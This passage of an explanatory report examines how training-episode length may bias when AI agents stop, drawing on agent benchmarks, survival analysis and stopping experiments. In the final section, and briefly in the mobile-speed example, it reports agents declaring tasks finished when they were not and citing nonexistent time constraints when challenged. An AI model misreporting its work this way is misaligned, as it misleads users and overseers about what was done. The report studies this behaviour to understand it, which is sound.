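# How the length of training episodes affects when AI agents stop working

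## How an agent stops, and what a length prior is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by alternating between producing output and reading results from an environment, such as a command line, a code repository or a web browser. Companies use agents to repair software, search for information and run experiments, and some of these jobs take hours. In most current systems, the agent decides when the work is finished. A good decision depends on how much of the task is done and what more effort would achieve. But the model has also learned from many texts, conversations and practice runs, and it may have picked up a tendency to stop at the length where those examples usually end. An agent with that tendency would quit some tasks too early and continue others for no benefit.

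The evidence for this is uneven. Researchers have documented early stopping well and have trained agents under different turn limits to see what changes. But the claim that ordinary text and chat data affect when agents stop rests mostly on inference.

### One run, from prompt to stop

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the company's Claude models, describes a short run. The user asks the model to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request to run the tests. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, manages its context and accepts or refuses its stops. It runs the tests and adds the result, three failures, to the history. The model then asks to read the source file and the test file. Next it edits the source and reruns the tests, which all pass. Its fourth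 output reports the fix in plain text and contains no tool call, so the harness ends the run and gives the text to the user.

A turn is one model output together with the response to it, so this run took four turns. Some sources use "turn" differently. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent but counts everything between two user messages as a single turn. A rollout is a complete recorded attempt, used in training or evaluation.

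Nothing in this loop checks that the work is complete. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent describes the loop as "purely mechanical", with the decision to stop left to the model. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that in 13 of them a signal from the model determines whether the run continues. Some harnesses, including Anthropic's, stop when the model produces an output with no tool call. Others stop when the model makes a dedicated call such as "final_answer", or when its text contains a fixed phrase.

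These rules can stop an agent by accident. Bolin notes that the closing message in OpenAI's agent may be a question to the user rather than an answer. When Wang and colleagues tested the no-tool-call rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote text when it should have acted. A stop decision, in which the agent itself ends its work, can therefore depend only on the form of one output.

A run can also be cut off from outside, when it reaches a limit on turns or time or fills its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The turn limit is the largest number of turns a rollout may take. A limit of two turns would have ended Anthropic's example before the edit, and the harness would have returned an error code with no final answer. Papers often call the turn limit the horizon and the cut-off truncation.

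### Stop hazard and survival

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one using those probabilities. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the decision to end the output, as Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. So for any fixed history, the chance that the agent stops at the next turn is the total probability of all the outputs that would end the run. An evaluator can't list all those outputs, but can estimate the chance by replaying the same history a hundred times and counting how often the run ends there.

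This chance is the stop hazard: the probability that an agent stops at a given turn if it is still working when that turn begins. If T is the turn at which it stops, then

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

The idea of a hazard comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before some event. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that may end an episode at any of 20 steps. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to the special token that ends a text.

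Survival is the probability that the agent is still working after turn t. It is the product of one minus the hazard over the turns so far:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Small hazards compound over many turns. An agent with a hazard of 5% at every turn has a 60% chance of still working after 10 turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50. With a hazard of 2%, its chance of still working after 50 turns is 36%. The difference between the two hazards is hard to notice at any single turn, but on a task that needs 50 turns it matters more than most differences in skill.

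A hazard reported in the literature may be for an event other than stopping. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains how success falls with task length by assuming a constant hazard of failing, but an agent can make a fatal mistake at turn 5 and keep working until turn 50. Runs that reach the limit also need care. Statisticians call them censored, because all anyone knows is that the agent lasted at least that long. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* treats runs that reach step 20 this way. Counting them as stops would make the hazard at the last step look far too high.

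### Where training exposes a model to length

Developers train a language model in stages, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. Developers usually mark the end of each document with a special token, so the model also learns where texts of a given kind tend to end.

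Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the same kind of prediction, using selected examples of a prompt and a good response. For agents, an example may be a whole run by a stronger model. Every complete example contains an ending, which the model learns to reproduce along with the rest.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the outputs in well-rewarded attempts more likely. An attempt ends when the model emits its end token or reaches a maximum length. Yang and colleagues observe that its length is therefore both a product of the model and an influence on the training. For an agent the maximum is often a turn limit, and the model gets no practice at anything beyond it. (It also matters whether the reward calculation treats a cut-off as a true ending.)

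### When an agent ought to stop

By the usual standard, an agent should keep working while the expected gain from more work exceeds its cost. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, places this rule in a literature on rational deliberation that goes back to Herbert Simon in the 1950s. An agent stops early if it quits while more work is still worthwhile under this rule, and over-extends if it continues after that. According to *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), stopping too early turns an unsupported intermediate state into a final answer, while going on indefinitely wastes calls and can compound risk.

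*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rule for agents that make repeated graded attempts at a task. The expected gain from one more step is the chance of an improvement multiplied by its expected size. If an agent has a 10% chance of improving its score and a typical improvement is 14 points, the step is worth 1.4 points. The agent should take the step if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

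Looking one step ahead is not always enough, though. In Anthropic's example, reading the two files fixed nothing, so its immediate gain was zero. Its value lay in the edit it made possible. *Learning When to Think* (2026) handles this with a recursion, which it states for steps of a model's internal computation but which carries over to turns. Let W(t) be the value of stopping at turn t, c the cost of a turn, and F(t) the best value obtainable from turn t onward, leaving out costs already paid. Then

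F(t) = max{ W(t), F(t+1) − c },

and stopping is optimal exactly when W(t) is at least F(t+1) − c. For an agent, whose later results are uncertain, F(t+1) is an expectation. Suppose the repair is worth 10 and each turn costs 1. After the first turn, stopping is worth 0. Two more turns bring the repair and leave 8, so the agent should continue, even though the very next turn yields nothing by itself.

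Elapsed time can be a legitimate factor in this calculation. In the model of Zheng and colleagues, the chance of a new best score may fall as a run goes on, because the easy improvements come first. A perfectly rational agent could then have a stop hazard that rises with the turn number.

### What counts as a length prior

A length prior is the part of the stop hazard that comes from how long the training examples were, for a given state of the task and a given value of continuing. It is a departure from the ideal rule, which ignores the length of past examples. For example, two copies of a model might be trained identically except for the length of the examples, then given the same history of the same unfinished task. If one stops 10% of the time and the other 4%, the gap of six percentage points is due to length. A length prior can push an agent towards stopping early or towards over-extension.

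The definition is strict because several other causes produce similar records. One is the reasoned stop, where the agent stops at turn 8 because the tests pass or because nothing else it could try is worth the effort. This is still a reasoned stop even if most training examples also ended at turn 8.

Failures of ability are harder to tell apart from a length prior. Wang and colleagues show a run in which an agent had to restore a customer's mobile data speed to at least 200 Mbps. It declared the task done when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps. The agent plainly stopped early, but it may have misread the measurement or forgotten the requirement, and a model with no length prior could make either error. A model can also judge the state of a problem correctly and still act badly on that judgment. Wang compared people with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they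 answer. The models wrote more on visual puzzles that took people longer, so their effort tracked difficulty. Yet among attempts at the same puzzle, failed attempts were longer than successful ones for models and shorter for people. Each model made only one attempt per puzzle, so part of that contrast may reflect differences between models.

Cut-offs are easy to distinguish from other stops if the harness logs them. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) gives each answer written under a token limit one of three codes: correct completion, incorrect completion, or unfinished at the limit. The rate of correct completions is the chance of finishing multiplied by the chance that a finished answer is correct, and an evaluator can use the codes to see which of the two is low. The codes do not show why an agent stopped early, because a stop caused by a length prior and one caused by a misread test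 result both count as incorrect completions.

A hazard that rises with the turn number doesn't establish a length prior either. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* fits a model with a separate baseline hazard for each step, plus terms for the experimental conditions. A length prior would show up in that baseline, but so would anything else that changes as a run goes on, including a real decline in the value of continuing.

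### How a turn limit filters the examples

A length prior could arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer has three equally common kinds of task, which need 4, 8 and 16 turns, and an agent that solves every task when it has enough turns. The developer keeps only successful runs as training examples. With a limit of 20 turns, the agent finishes all three kinds, and the examples average 9.3 turns. With a limit of 10, every run on a 16-turn task is cut off and excluded, so the average falls to 6.

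The hazards in the surviving data also change. The last row of the table shows what happens if the developer keeps the unfinished runs too, up to the cut-off.

| Runs in the training data | Average length | Hazard at turn 4 | Hazard at turn 8 | Hazard at turn 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 20, successes only | 9.3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Limit of 10, successes only | 6 | 1/2 | 1 | no examples |
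| Limit of 10, unfinished runs kept | 7.3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | no examples |

With the lower limit and the filter, every run still going at turn 8 stops there. The unfinished runs would have shown that half of the runs still going at that turn should continue. At the turns the data still cover, discarding long runs distorts the hazard more than the limit itself does.

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) kept only finished runs when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 59,000 runs from a stronger model. They then trained four versions on the same runs, cut after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, and tested them on command-line tasks. The 4,000-token version quit too soon after an error, while the 16,000-token version persisted too much. The 16,000-token version's successful runs averaged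 12.7 turns, compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token version, and it had no more successes overall.

That looks like a length prior, but the experiment does not isolate one. Cutting a run shortens it but also removes the later content, where the stronger model diagnosed and repaired its mistakes. The 4,000-token agent showed gaps in skill on one web-scraping task, where it dismissed the faulty output as acceptable or edited the wrong file. Cutting also resembles the last row of the table more than the middle one, because it does not change how frequent stops are in the retained part.

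A more basic reason why filtered data need not produce a length prior is that the data fit more than one stopping rule. In the invented case, every surviving run ends exactly when its task is done. A model could learn from those runs to stop on completion, and would then handle a 16-turn task correctly despite never having seen one. It could equally learn to stop at around turn 8. Finding out which rule a model learns requires an experiment.

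### Why open-ended tasks expose the bias most

A model that has learned some of each rule will show the length prior mainly when the task provides little other evidence about whether to stop. A rough calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a prior expectation with evidence, illustrates this. At turn 4, without any test results, the chance that the run is at its end is one in three based on the 20-turn data and one in two based on the filtered 10-turn data. If the agent then sees a failing test, and such a failure is a hundred times more likely in an unfinished task than in a finished one, the chances fall to about 0.5% and 1%, and the training lengths hardly matter.

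Open-ended tasks are like the second case. An agent can see when it has fixed failing tests, but a request to make a program faster has no observable end, because a faster version may always exist. The tasks that Zheng and colleagues studied are largely open-ended research-engineering problems with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Only the agent's best score counts, so a failed further attempt cannot lower it. The only reason to stop early is to save time, yet about two thirds of the runs on one benchmark ended because the agent stopped. Anthropic warns in its documentation of the opposite outcome, where a run without limits can go on for a long time on a prompt such as "improve this codebase".

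## Recording when agents stop on long tasks

An evaluator who keeps only the final score of each run cannot tell an agent that ran out of time from one that stopped early. Suppose two agents each score 60 points on a ten-hour task. One reached 60 after two hours and stopped, while the other reached it in the last ten minutes and was still improving at the deadline. A longer limit would help only the second agent. The evaluator therefore needs to record each run's progress and how it ended.

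Two benchmarks of long tasks come close to providing one. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 36 research and engineering tasks, each of which gives the agent a working but poorly performing program and between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of software tasks that allows up to 20 hours for each and gives every model five attempts. Zheng and colleagues analysed 665 AutoLab runs that they carried out themselves with seven models, and 1,517 public FrontierSWE runs of nine models.

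### What to log

AutoLab agents save versions of their work as they go. Zheng and colleagues ran the scoring program on every saved version and obtained a score for 95% of them, so they could reconstruct each run's best score at any moment. The AutoLab logs also record how each run ended. For FrontierSWE, only 724 of the 1,517 runs have a complete, time-stamped series of grades, and none has a stated reason for ending. The public leaderboard gives average times per task, but these averages can't be used to calculate a stop hazard because they mix early stops with runs that lasted to the deadline.

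These gaps suggest what an evaluator should keep for every run:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every intermediate score, with the time and turn | Finding the best score so far and whether the run was still improving |
| Time and turns used, and the limit on each | Estimating the stop hazard |
| What ended the run: the agent, a limit or a fault | Separating stops from cut-offs and crashes |
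| The final message, in full | Separating claims of completion from questions and malformed tool calls |
| Whether the harness accepts stops, and what the prompt states about limits | Comparing runs made under different conditions |

Zheng and colleagues excluded 91 of their 756 AutoLab runs because of infrastructure interruptions or incomplete records. Counting those runs as stops would have exaggerated how often agents quit.

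Logging turns as well as hours is useful because an agent that waits an hour for a training job may use a single turn, while one that edits a small program may use a hundred. Zheng and colleagues measure time as a share of each task's declared time limit. That measure suits a study of wasted hours, but a stopping habit learned from training examples would more plausibly depend on turns or tokens.

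### Who ended the runs

Agents ended 66% of the AutoLab runs, at a median of 32% of the time budget, or about 38 minutes into a two-hour task. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour deadline, at a median of 53% of the allowed time. The FrontierSWE records don't include the cause, but 98.5% of the runs that ended early had a graded submission in their last 5%. This fits an agent handing in its work much better than it fits a crash.

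Models differed widely in when they stopped. GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its AutoLab runs itself and typically used 21% of the budget, while GLM-5.2 ended 38% of its runs itself and typically used the whole budget. On FrontierSWE, the share of runs that ended early ranged from 38% to 100% across models.

In an earlier set of 17 models, Xu and colleagues had seen some agents quit after minimal exploration and others spend the whole budget without producing a valid solution. Persistence in testing and revising predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did. This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, because a more capable agent has more worthwhile things left to try and so more reason to continue.

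### What came just before a stop

If agents weighed the value of further work, one might expect them to stop when their results stop improving. Zheng and colleagues tested this by comparing runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget. Task difficulty, model ability and elapsed time are the same in these runs, so only differences in their histories can explain why one stops and another continues.

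Runs that had improved more recently were more likely to stop. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement cut the odds of stopping by about 41% on AutoLab and 35% on FrontierSWE. Submissions explain this pattern, because an improvement can register only when the agent submits work. Once the analysis accounted for the time since the last graded submission, neither recent improvement nor the current score predicted stopping. The final submission before a stop set a new best only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the same runs' other submissions.

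So agents stop after a submission rather than a stall. But submitting may not cause the stop, because an agent that has already decided to finish will usually save its work first. Some of the AutoLab data support this explanation. About a fifth of saved versions had descriptions with wrap-up wording, and the agent stopped soon after 31% of these, compared with 5% of the others.

In 86.7% of the AutoLab stops, the agent claimed in its final message that the work was complete. In 26.4%, it claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. These stronger claims were somewhat more reliable. Another run of the same model later overtook 24% of the runs with these claims, compared with 46% of the runs with other completion claims.

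Only 3.4% of the messages mention time, and agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of runs. Length could still have affected when agents stopped, because a length prior could make an agent more likely to write "the work is complete" at a familiar length, without the agent reporting that length was a factor. But the messages make it unlikely that most agents were deliberately saving the user's time.

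About 11% of the stops were accidental. The agent announced its next step and then ended its output, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who was not there. Other runs later overtook 66% of the runs that stopped this way. These accidents can occur when a missing tool call ends the run, and an evaluator who counts them as judgments about the task will overstate how readily the agent gives up.

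### What the stopped runs left behind

To estimate how many points agents lost by stopping, Zheng and colleagues compared each stopped run with runs of the same model on the same task that were still working at that moment and had scores within five points of it (on a scale of 100). By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab (95% interval 2.2 to 7.7) and 7.2 on FrontierSWE (4.6 to 9.3).

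The comparison isn't an experiment. A run may have continued because the agent had a promising idea, in which case its gains overstate what the stopped run would have achieved. Closer matching on AutoLab, including on recent gains and the time since the last improvement, gave estimates from 4.7 to 8.4 points, so the measured differences between the runs don't explain the result away. Neither benchmark made a stopped agent continue, which would be the direct test. (EdgeBench, a benchmark whose harness refuses early stops, does show substantial gains after the sixth hour, but it publishes only averages.)

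Whether these stops count as early also depends on how much each hour costs. These benchmarks give no credit for unused hours, so an agent gains nothing by stopping while it could still score more points. A company that pays for every hour might reasonably give up 4.8 points to save two thirds of the budget.

### Headroom and the value of continuing

Developers often stop a process once it has gone a certain time without improving. Zheng and colleagues argue that time without improvement is the wrong quantity to use. They describe two runs of GLM-5.2 on one AutoLab task. When 35% of the budget had been used, each run had gone about 10% of the budget without a new best score. The run at 65 points later gained 22.7 more, while the run at 91 points gained 1.0.

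On both benchmarks, a stall made the next improvement less likely to come soon but didn't make it smaller. Each time the time since the last improvement doubled, the odds of a new best score in the next step fell by 26% on FrontierSWE and 8% on AutoLab, though the interval for AutoLab just includes no effect. The size of the next improvement was predicted by headroom, the distance between a run's best score so far and a reference score for the task. When a run was 10 points behind the others, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. The average improvement was 14.2 points on AutoLab and 9.9 on FrontierSWE.

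Their stopping model builds both findings into the one-step rule described earlier. The chance of an improvement is π(x), which falls as the time since the last one, x, grows. Its expected size is μ(g), which rises with the headroom, g. If a step costs c, its expected net gain is

D = π(x) × μ(g) − c.

The agent should continue when D is positive. It should stop when π(0) × μ(g) is at most c, meaning the step would not be worthwhile even immediately after an improvement. The best score never falls, so headroom can never grow, and the chance of an improvement can never exceed the current value of π(0). Every later step would therefore also have an expected gain of at most c.

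Between these two cases, the length of the stall can matter. Suppose each step carries a 1-point penalty, an improvement closes half the headroom on average, and the chance of an improvement is 10% after a recent one and 6% after a long stall. With headroom of 40, the expected gain from a step is 2 points after a recent improvement and 1.2 after a long stall, so the agent should continue in both cases. With headroom of 10, the gains are 0.5 and 0.3, so it should stop in both. In this example, the stall can change the decision only when headroom is between 20 and about 33. Zheng and colleagues estimate that, in the recorded runs, taking the stall into account left the one-step decision unchanged at 80% of steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE.

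Zheng and colleagues measured headroom against a reference score, the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the same task. This is hard to do outside benchmarks because a company with a new problem doesn't have those scores. Using the highest possible score as the reference instead still helped on AutoLab, but had no clear benefit on FrontierSWE, where most scores are far below the maximum.

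### Replaying the runs with restarts

Because the intermediate scores are saved, an evaluator can work out what score a model would have reached under a different harness rule. Zheng and colleagues replayed a rule that ends runs sooner by cutting the recorded run where the rule would have ended it. They replayed a restart by adding another recorded run of the same model on the same task, limited to the remaining time, and kept the best score from all the attempts.

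| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits | A single run | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Also restart after 20% of the budget without improvement | Restarting on quits alone | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Give a working run's time to a fresh run at 10% of the budget | Letting it continue | −5.8 | −5.1 |
| Restart on quits but return the last attempt's final state | A single run | −7.7 | −8.6 |

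Restarting an agent when it quits helps mainly because it uses time the agent would have left unused. These restarts added 0.26 task budgets of agent time on AutoLab and 0.20 on FrontierSWE. Zheng and colleagues compared restarting with a fixed plan of two shorter runs given the same agent time. Restarting was 9.6 points better on FrontierSWE but not clearly better on AutoLab. Restarting a stalled run does harm because it discards accumulated work, often when the run could still have improved a good deal.

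They also replayed a controller based on headroom. Every 2.5% of the budget, it looks up how much other models' runs gained from a similar headroom and elapsed time. It ends the run when the expected gain is too small for the time it would take, and restarts when the agent quits. Using half a task budget on average, it beat the best of the simpler rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. The same controller gained 2.6 and 1.2 points when it used the time since the last improvement instead of headroom.

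On AutoLab, the two remedies helped different models. Restarts added 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tend to stop early. The controller added 14.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which typically used 95% of the budget and often kept working after its productive phase. A single average for "persistence" would hide that some models need to stop later and others sooner.

All of these results depend on the assumption that an agent behaves the same way in a restarted run with less time available. This is plausible for these models because they rarely check the clock, but it may not hold for an agent that plans around its deadline.

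### How persistence changes the rankings

An agent's score at a deadline depends on both how well it works and how long it works before stopping. To separate the two on AutoLab, Zheng and colleagues divided each model's gain after the first 5% of the budget by either the declared time or the time it actually worked.

| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median budget used | Gain per declared budget (rank) | Gain per budget of working time (rank) |
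|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

The two models that stop earliest rank lowest on the usual measure but highest on the other. Part of this reversal is an artefact, because easy improvements come early and short runs contain little else. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared all the models between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most of each model's runs were still going. Gemini 3.1 Pro still ranked first and GPT-5.5 ranked third, so the reversal is mostly real.

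The harness can change which model scores higher. In single runs, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 9.2 points. When the harness restarted agents after they quit, Claude Opus 4.7 trailed by 3.4 points, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

Early stops also distort plots of average score against time, which evaluators use to judge whether longer runs are worthwhile. The average gain at any moment is the share of runs still working multiplied by the rate at which those runs improve. On AutoLab, the slope of the curve fell from 79.7 points per budget early on to 9.1 later, while the share of runs still working fell from 81% to 44%. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add up, the endings account for

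ln(0.81 / 0.44) / ln(79.7 / 9.1) ≈ 28%

of the flattening. An evaluator who read the whole decline as exhaustion would underrate the value of more working time.

These results don't show that a length prior caused the differences in persistence. All seven models used the same harness, so the software alone is unlikely to explain them. But the models differ in training data, reward rules and ability to judge their own work, and any of these could make one stop at 21% of the budget and another at 95%.

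The close comparisons between runs of one model also can't show the effect of length, because they hold elapsed time fixed. If a model had learned to finish at around 40 minutes whatever the state of the task, the stop hazard would jump at 40 minutes in all its runs, and comparing the runs at that moment would cancel out the jump. These comparisons are good for finding out what affects stopping besides length. To measure the effect of length itself, a researcher would have to vary length while holding the state of the task constant.

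### Submitting too early and too late

A simpler way to study how long an agent chooses to work is to remove the choice and see what changes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *UltraHorizon* with five models in three environments whose rules the agent has to discover. In Mystery Grid, the agent moves around a board and works out how five letters affect its score or energy. In Sequence Exploration, it enters pairs of letter sequences and infers five hidden transformations. In the Alien Genetics Laboratory, it crosses imaginary organisms to learn how they inherit their traits.

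Luo and colleagues added a fixed setting because they had noticed some models submitting too early and others too late. In this setting, the agent had to take 50 steps in the first two environments and 25 in the genetics task before it could submit. In the free setting, the agent submitted whenever it chose. The table gives the average number of tool calls in the fixed setting, then in the free setting. Taking notes and running calculations count as calls but not as steps.

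| Model | Mystery Grid | Sequence Exploration | Genetics Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 → 110 | 93 → 22 | 71 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 → 72 | 85 → 23 | 69 → 33 |
| GLM-4.5 | 88 → 91 | 54 → 18 | unclear → 133 |
| Kimi K2 | 85 → 63 | 67 → 18 | 54 → 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89 → 138 | 99 → 25 | 66 → 17 |

(The published fixed-setting figure for GLM-4.5 in the genetics task repeats its Mystery Grid figure to two decimal places and looks like a copying error.)

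Every model stopped early in Sequence Exploration when it could. In Mystery Grid, three of the five models did more work than in the fixed setting. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B worked longer in Mystery Grid but stopped far sooner in the other two environments, so if these models have a length prior, it depends on the kind of task.

Shorter runs did not always score lower. Qwen3-235B lost 6.4 points in Sequence Exploration when it was free to stop, as one would expect from stopping early. But in the genetics task, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points with less than half as many tool calls, and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher with a sixth as many. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed limit had left Gemini 2.5 Pro too little room to explore, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in its average number of calls.

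Forcing an agent to continue didn't reliably help either. Luo and colleagues gave GLM-4.5 limits from 25 to 150 steps, with 32 runs at each. Its score peaked at 125 steps in Mystery Grid and at 25 in the genetics task. The runs probably lost information as they grew longer, because the harness discarded the oldest messages once there were more than 200. Clearing the history and having the agent reread its own notes worked better. Some agents that seem to have worked too long may therefore have lost the earlier results they needed to make further work worthwhile.

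The 33 people who tried the same tasks, submitting when they felt confident, averaged 26.5 points, against 14.3 for the best model, so there was more for the models to find. But the models' low scores make it hard to say when they should have stopped, since a model that can't work out the rules gains little from another 20 experiments.

### Searching after the source has failed

Over-extension is easier to establish when the researcher knows that further work is useless and can check whether the agent also judges it useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a case with questions that require two facts from a small collection of paragraphs. The agent could take up to eight actions to search the collection, look up a keyword or give its final answer. In one condition, the search tool was broken from the start and returned only unrelated paragraphs.

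After each result, Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether that result had been useful. The original run continued without the question, so asking could not affect it. Every model whose judgments they recorded rated the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time.

The agents usually kept working after judging five results in a row useless. At that point, Qwen3-8B gave an answer on 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282, and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 also answered only 1 of 284, although it was right on 114 when the harness made it answer at that point.

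For the three smallest models, answering after the fifth useless result succeeded 15–17% of the time. What they did instead succeeded at most 7% of the time and took about 2.5 more tool calls. This meets the definition of over-extension, although the agents could not know that the tool would never recover.

Most of these runs were cut off at the action limit, so their length depended on the limit. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to 16 actions without mentioning it in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B went from 7.9 tool calls per question to about 15.5. Their success rate with the broken tool stayed at or below about 1%, so an evaluator who logged only success would have seen almost no change.

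Two models behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 69 of 100 questions with the broken tool, and when it stopped depended partly on the evidence. But it still used up its limit on 45% of the questions where five results in a row had been judged useless. Qwen2.5-7B made both kinds of error, stopping too early and continuing too long. It answered about half the questions, typically at its second action, which is too soon to tell whether a tool has failed. When it reached five useless results, it nearly always kept going.

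The basic prompt did not say that the agent could answer from memory or that a missing answer counted as wrong, so Zhang and colleagues tried adding both. Permission to answer from memory barely changed the behavior of two of the three smallest models. It made Qwen3-8B stop sooner, but often before it had seen any genuine result from a tool that would have recovered. Stating the limit on actions moved most of the small models' answers to the last permitted action. When the stated limit was 16 instead of 8, they typically answered at action 16, made about twice as many calls to the broken tool and did no better.

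Taking the decision away from the agent did work. When the harness allowed only a final answer after five consecutive judgments of "useless", the success rate across all conditions rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The threshold suited the experiment, in which a tool either recovered within three failures or never did. In a further test where the tool recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21 points.

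Zhang and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the main test runs but did not file them with an outside registry, and they devised their main measure after seeing some results. They then repeated the central tests on 300 new questions, and all nineteen predictions held.

That measure is useful well beyond broken search tools. When a tool fails from the start, more failures also mean more elapsed turns, so an agent that stops more often after four or five failures than after one or two may not be responding to evidence. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action, whatever it had seen, scored +0.50 on a test comparing those stopping rates. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs in which every result so far had seemed useless with runs, at the same action, in which the latest result had seemed useless but an earlier one had helped. An agent that always stops at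 a fixed action scores zero on this comparison. Without extra instructions, the four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02, so a longer run of failures did not make them more likely to stop.

With its limit stated in the prompt, Qwen3-32B scored +0.32 on the simple test and appeared to be responding to the evidence, but it scored 0.00 when compared at matched actions. It was stopping according to the number of actions taken, and when the limit doubled, it made 46% more tool calls for no gain. Because the prompt supplied the limit, Qwen3-32B is a much weaker candidate for a length prior than an agent that gave the same result with no limit in its prompt.

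## Testing whether length itself drives the decision to stop

To test whether length itself makes an agent stop, a researcher needs to list the other possible causes and run experiments whose results would differ depending on the cause.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed such a list, based on work with Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described Greenblatt's observations. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and reported that it had finished. It mostly skipped parts that were difficult or hard to check. When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually said immediately that it had not. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, Opus 4.5 cited time constraints that did not exist or called the gap future work. In some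 runs, the agent checked Greenblatt's conditions for stopping, found that they were not met, and stopped anyway.

Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6, which has a window of a million tokens, tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. These are impressions from unusually hard tasks, and Greenblatt gives no counts. If they are accurate, the two models do not share a single stopping length.

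### The suspected causes

The first possible cause Greenblatt names is the length penalty, which deducts reward for each token, turn or unit of time used. A penalty that suits short training tasks could teach a model to stop too soon on a long one, where each further hour brings only a small gain. Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, similarly says in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) that models quietly do less than users asked when developers push too hard for concise answers.

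An agent might also stop early because it was trained without compaction, which replaces earlier parts of its history with a summary so that it can continue within its context window. Without compaction, a full window ends the run, so the model would learn to wrap up before the window filled. It might still do so in a harness that offers compaction.

Long tasks also give an agent many chances to stop. A mistaken stop is final, while an agent that wrongly continues can stop one turn later. With a stop hazard of 1% per turn, the chance of stopping within 100 turns is

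1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

For 90% of runs to last 100 turns, the chance of stopping at each turn would have to be about 0.1%. Occasional errors of judgment could therefore end most long runs even if the agents had no bias towards stopping. Greenblatt doubts that such errors explain most of the problem, because the agents stopped early despite strong instructions to be thorough and were never unreasonably thorough.

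The last two possible causes of stopping early are inaccurate notes and training against repetition. When several copies of a model work on one project, one copy may write that the project is complete, and later copies may accept this note despite evidence to the contrary. Developers also train models not to repeat themselves endlessly, which could generalise into avoiding anything that resembles being stuck.

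Readers of Greenblatt's list suggested other causes. One proposed narrative completion, in which the model learns from pretraining text how stories end and ends its work the same way. Another blamed partial grading, where only some of a training task's requirements are checked, so a model can skip the rest without penalty. A third pointed out that training material probably contains many more short examples than long ones, which is the most direct way for a model to learn a length prior.

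Each of these makes a prediction that could turn out to be false:

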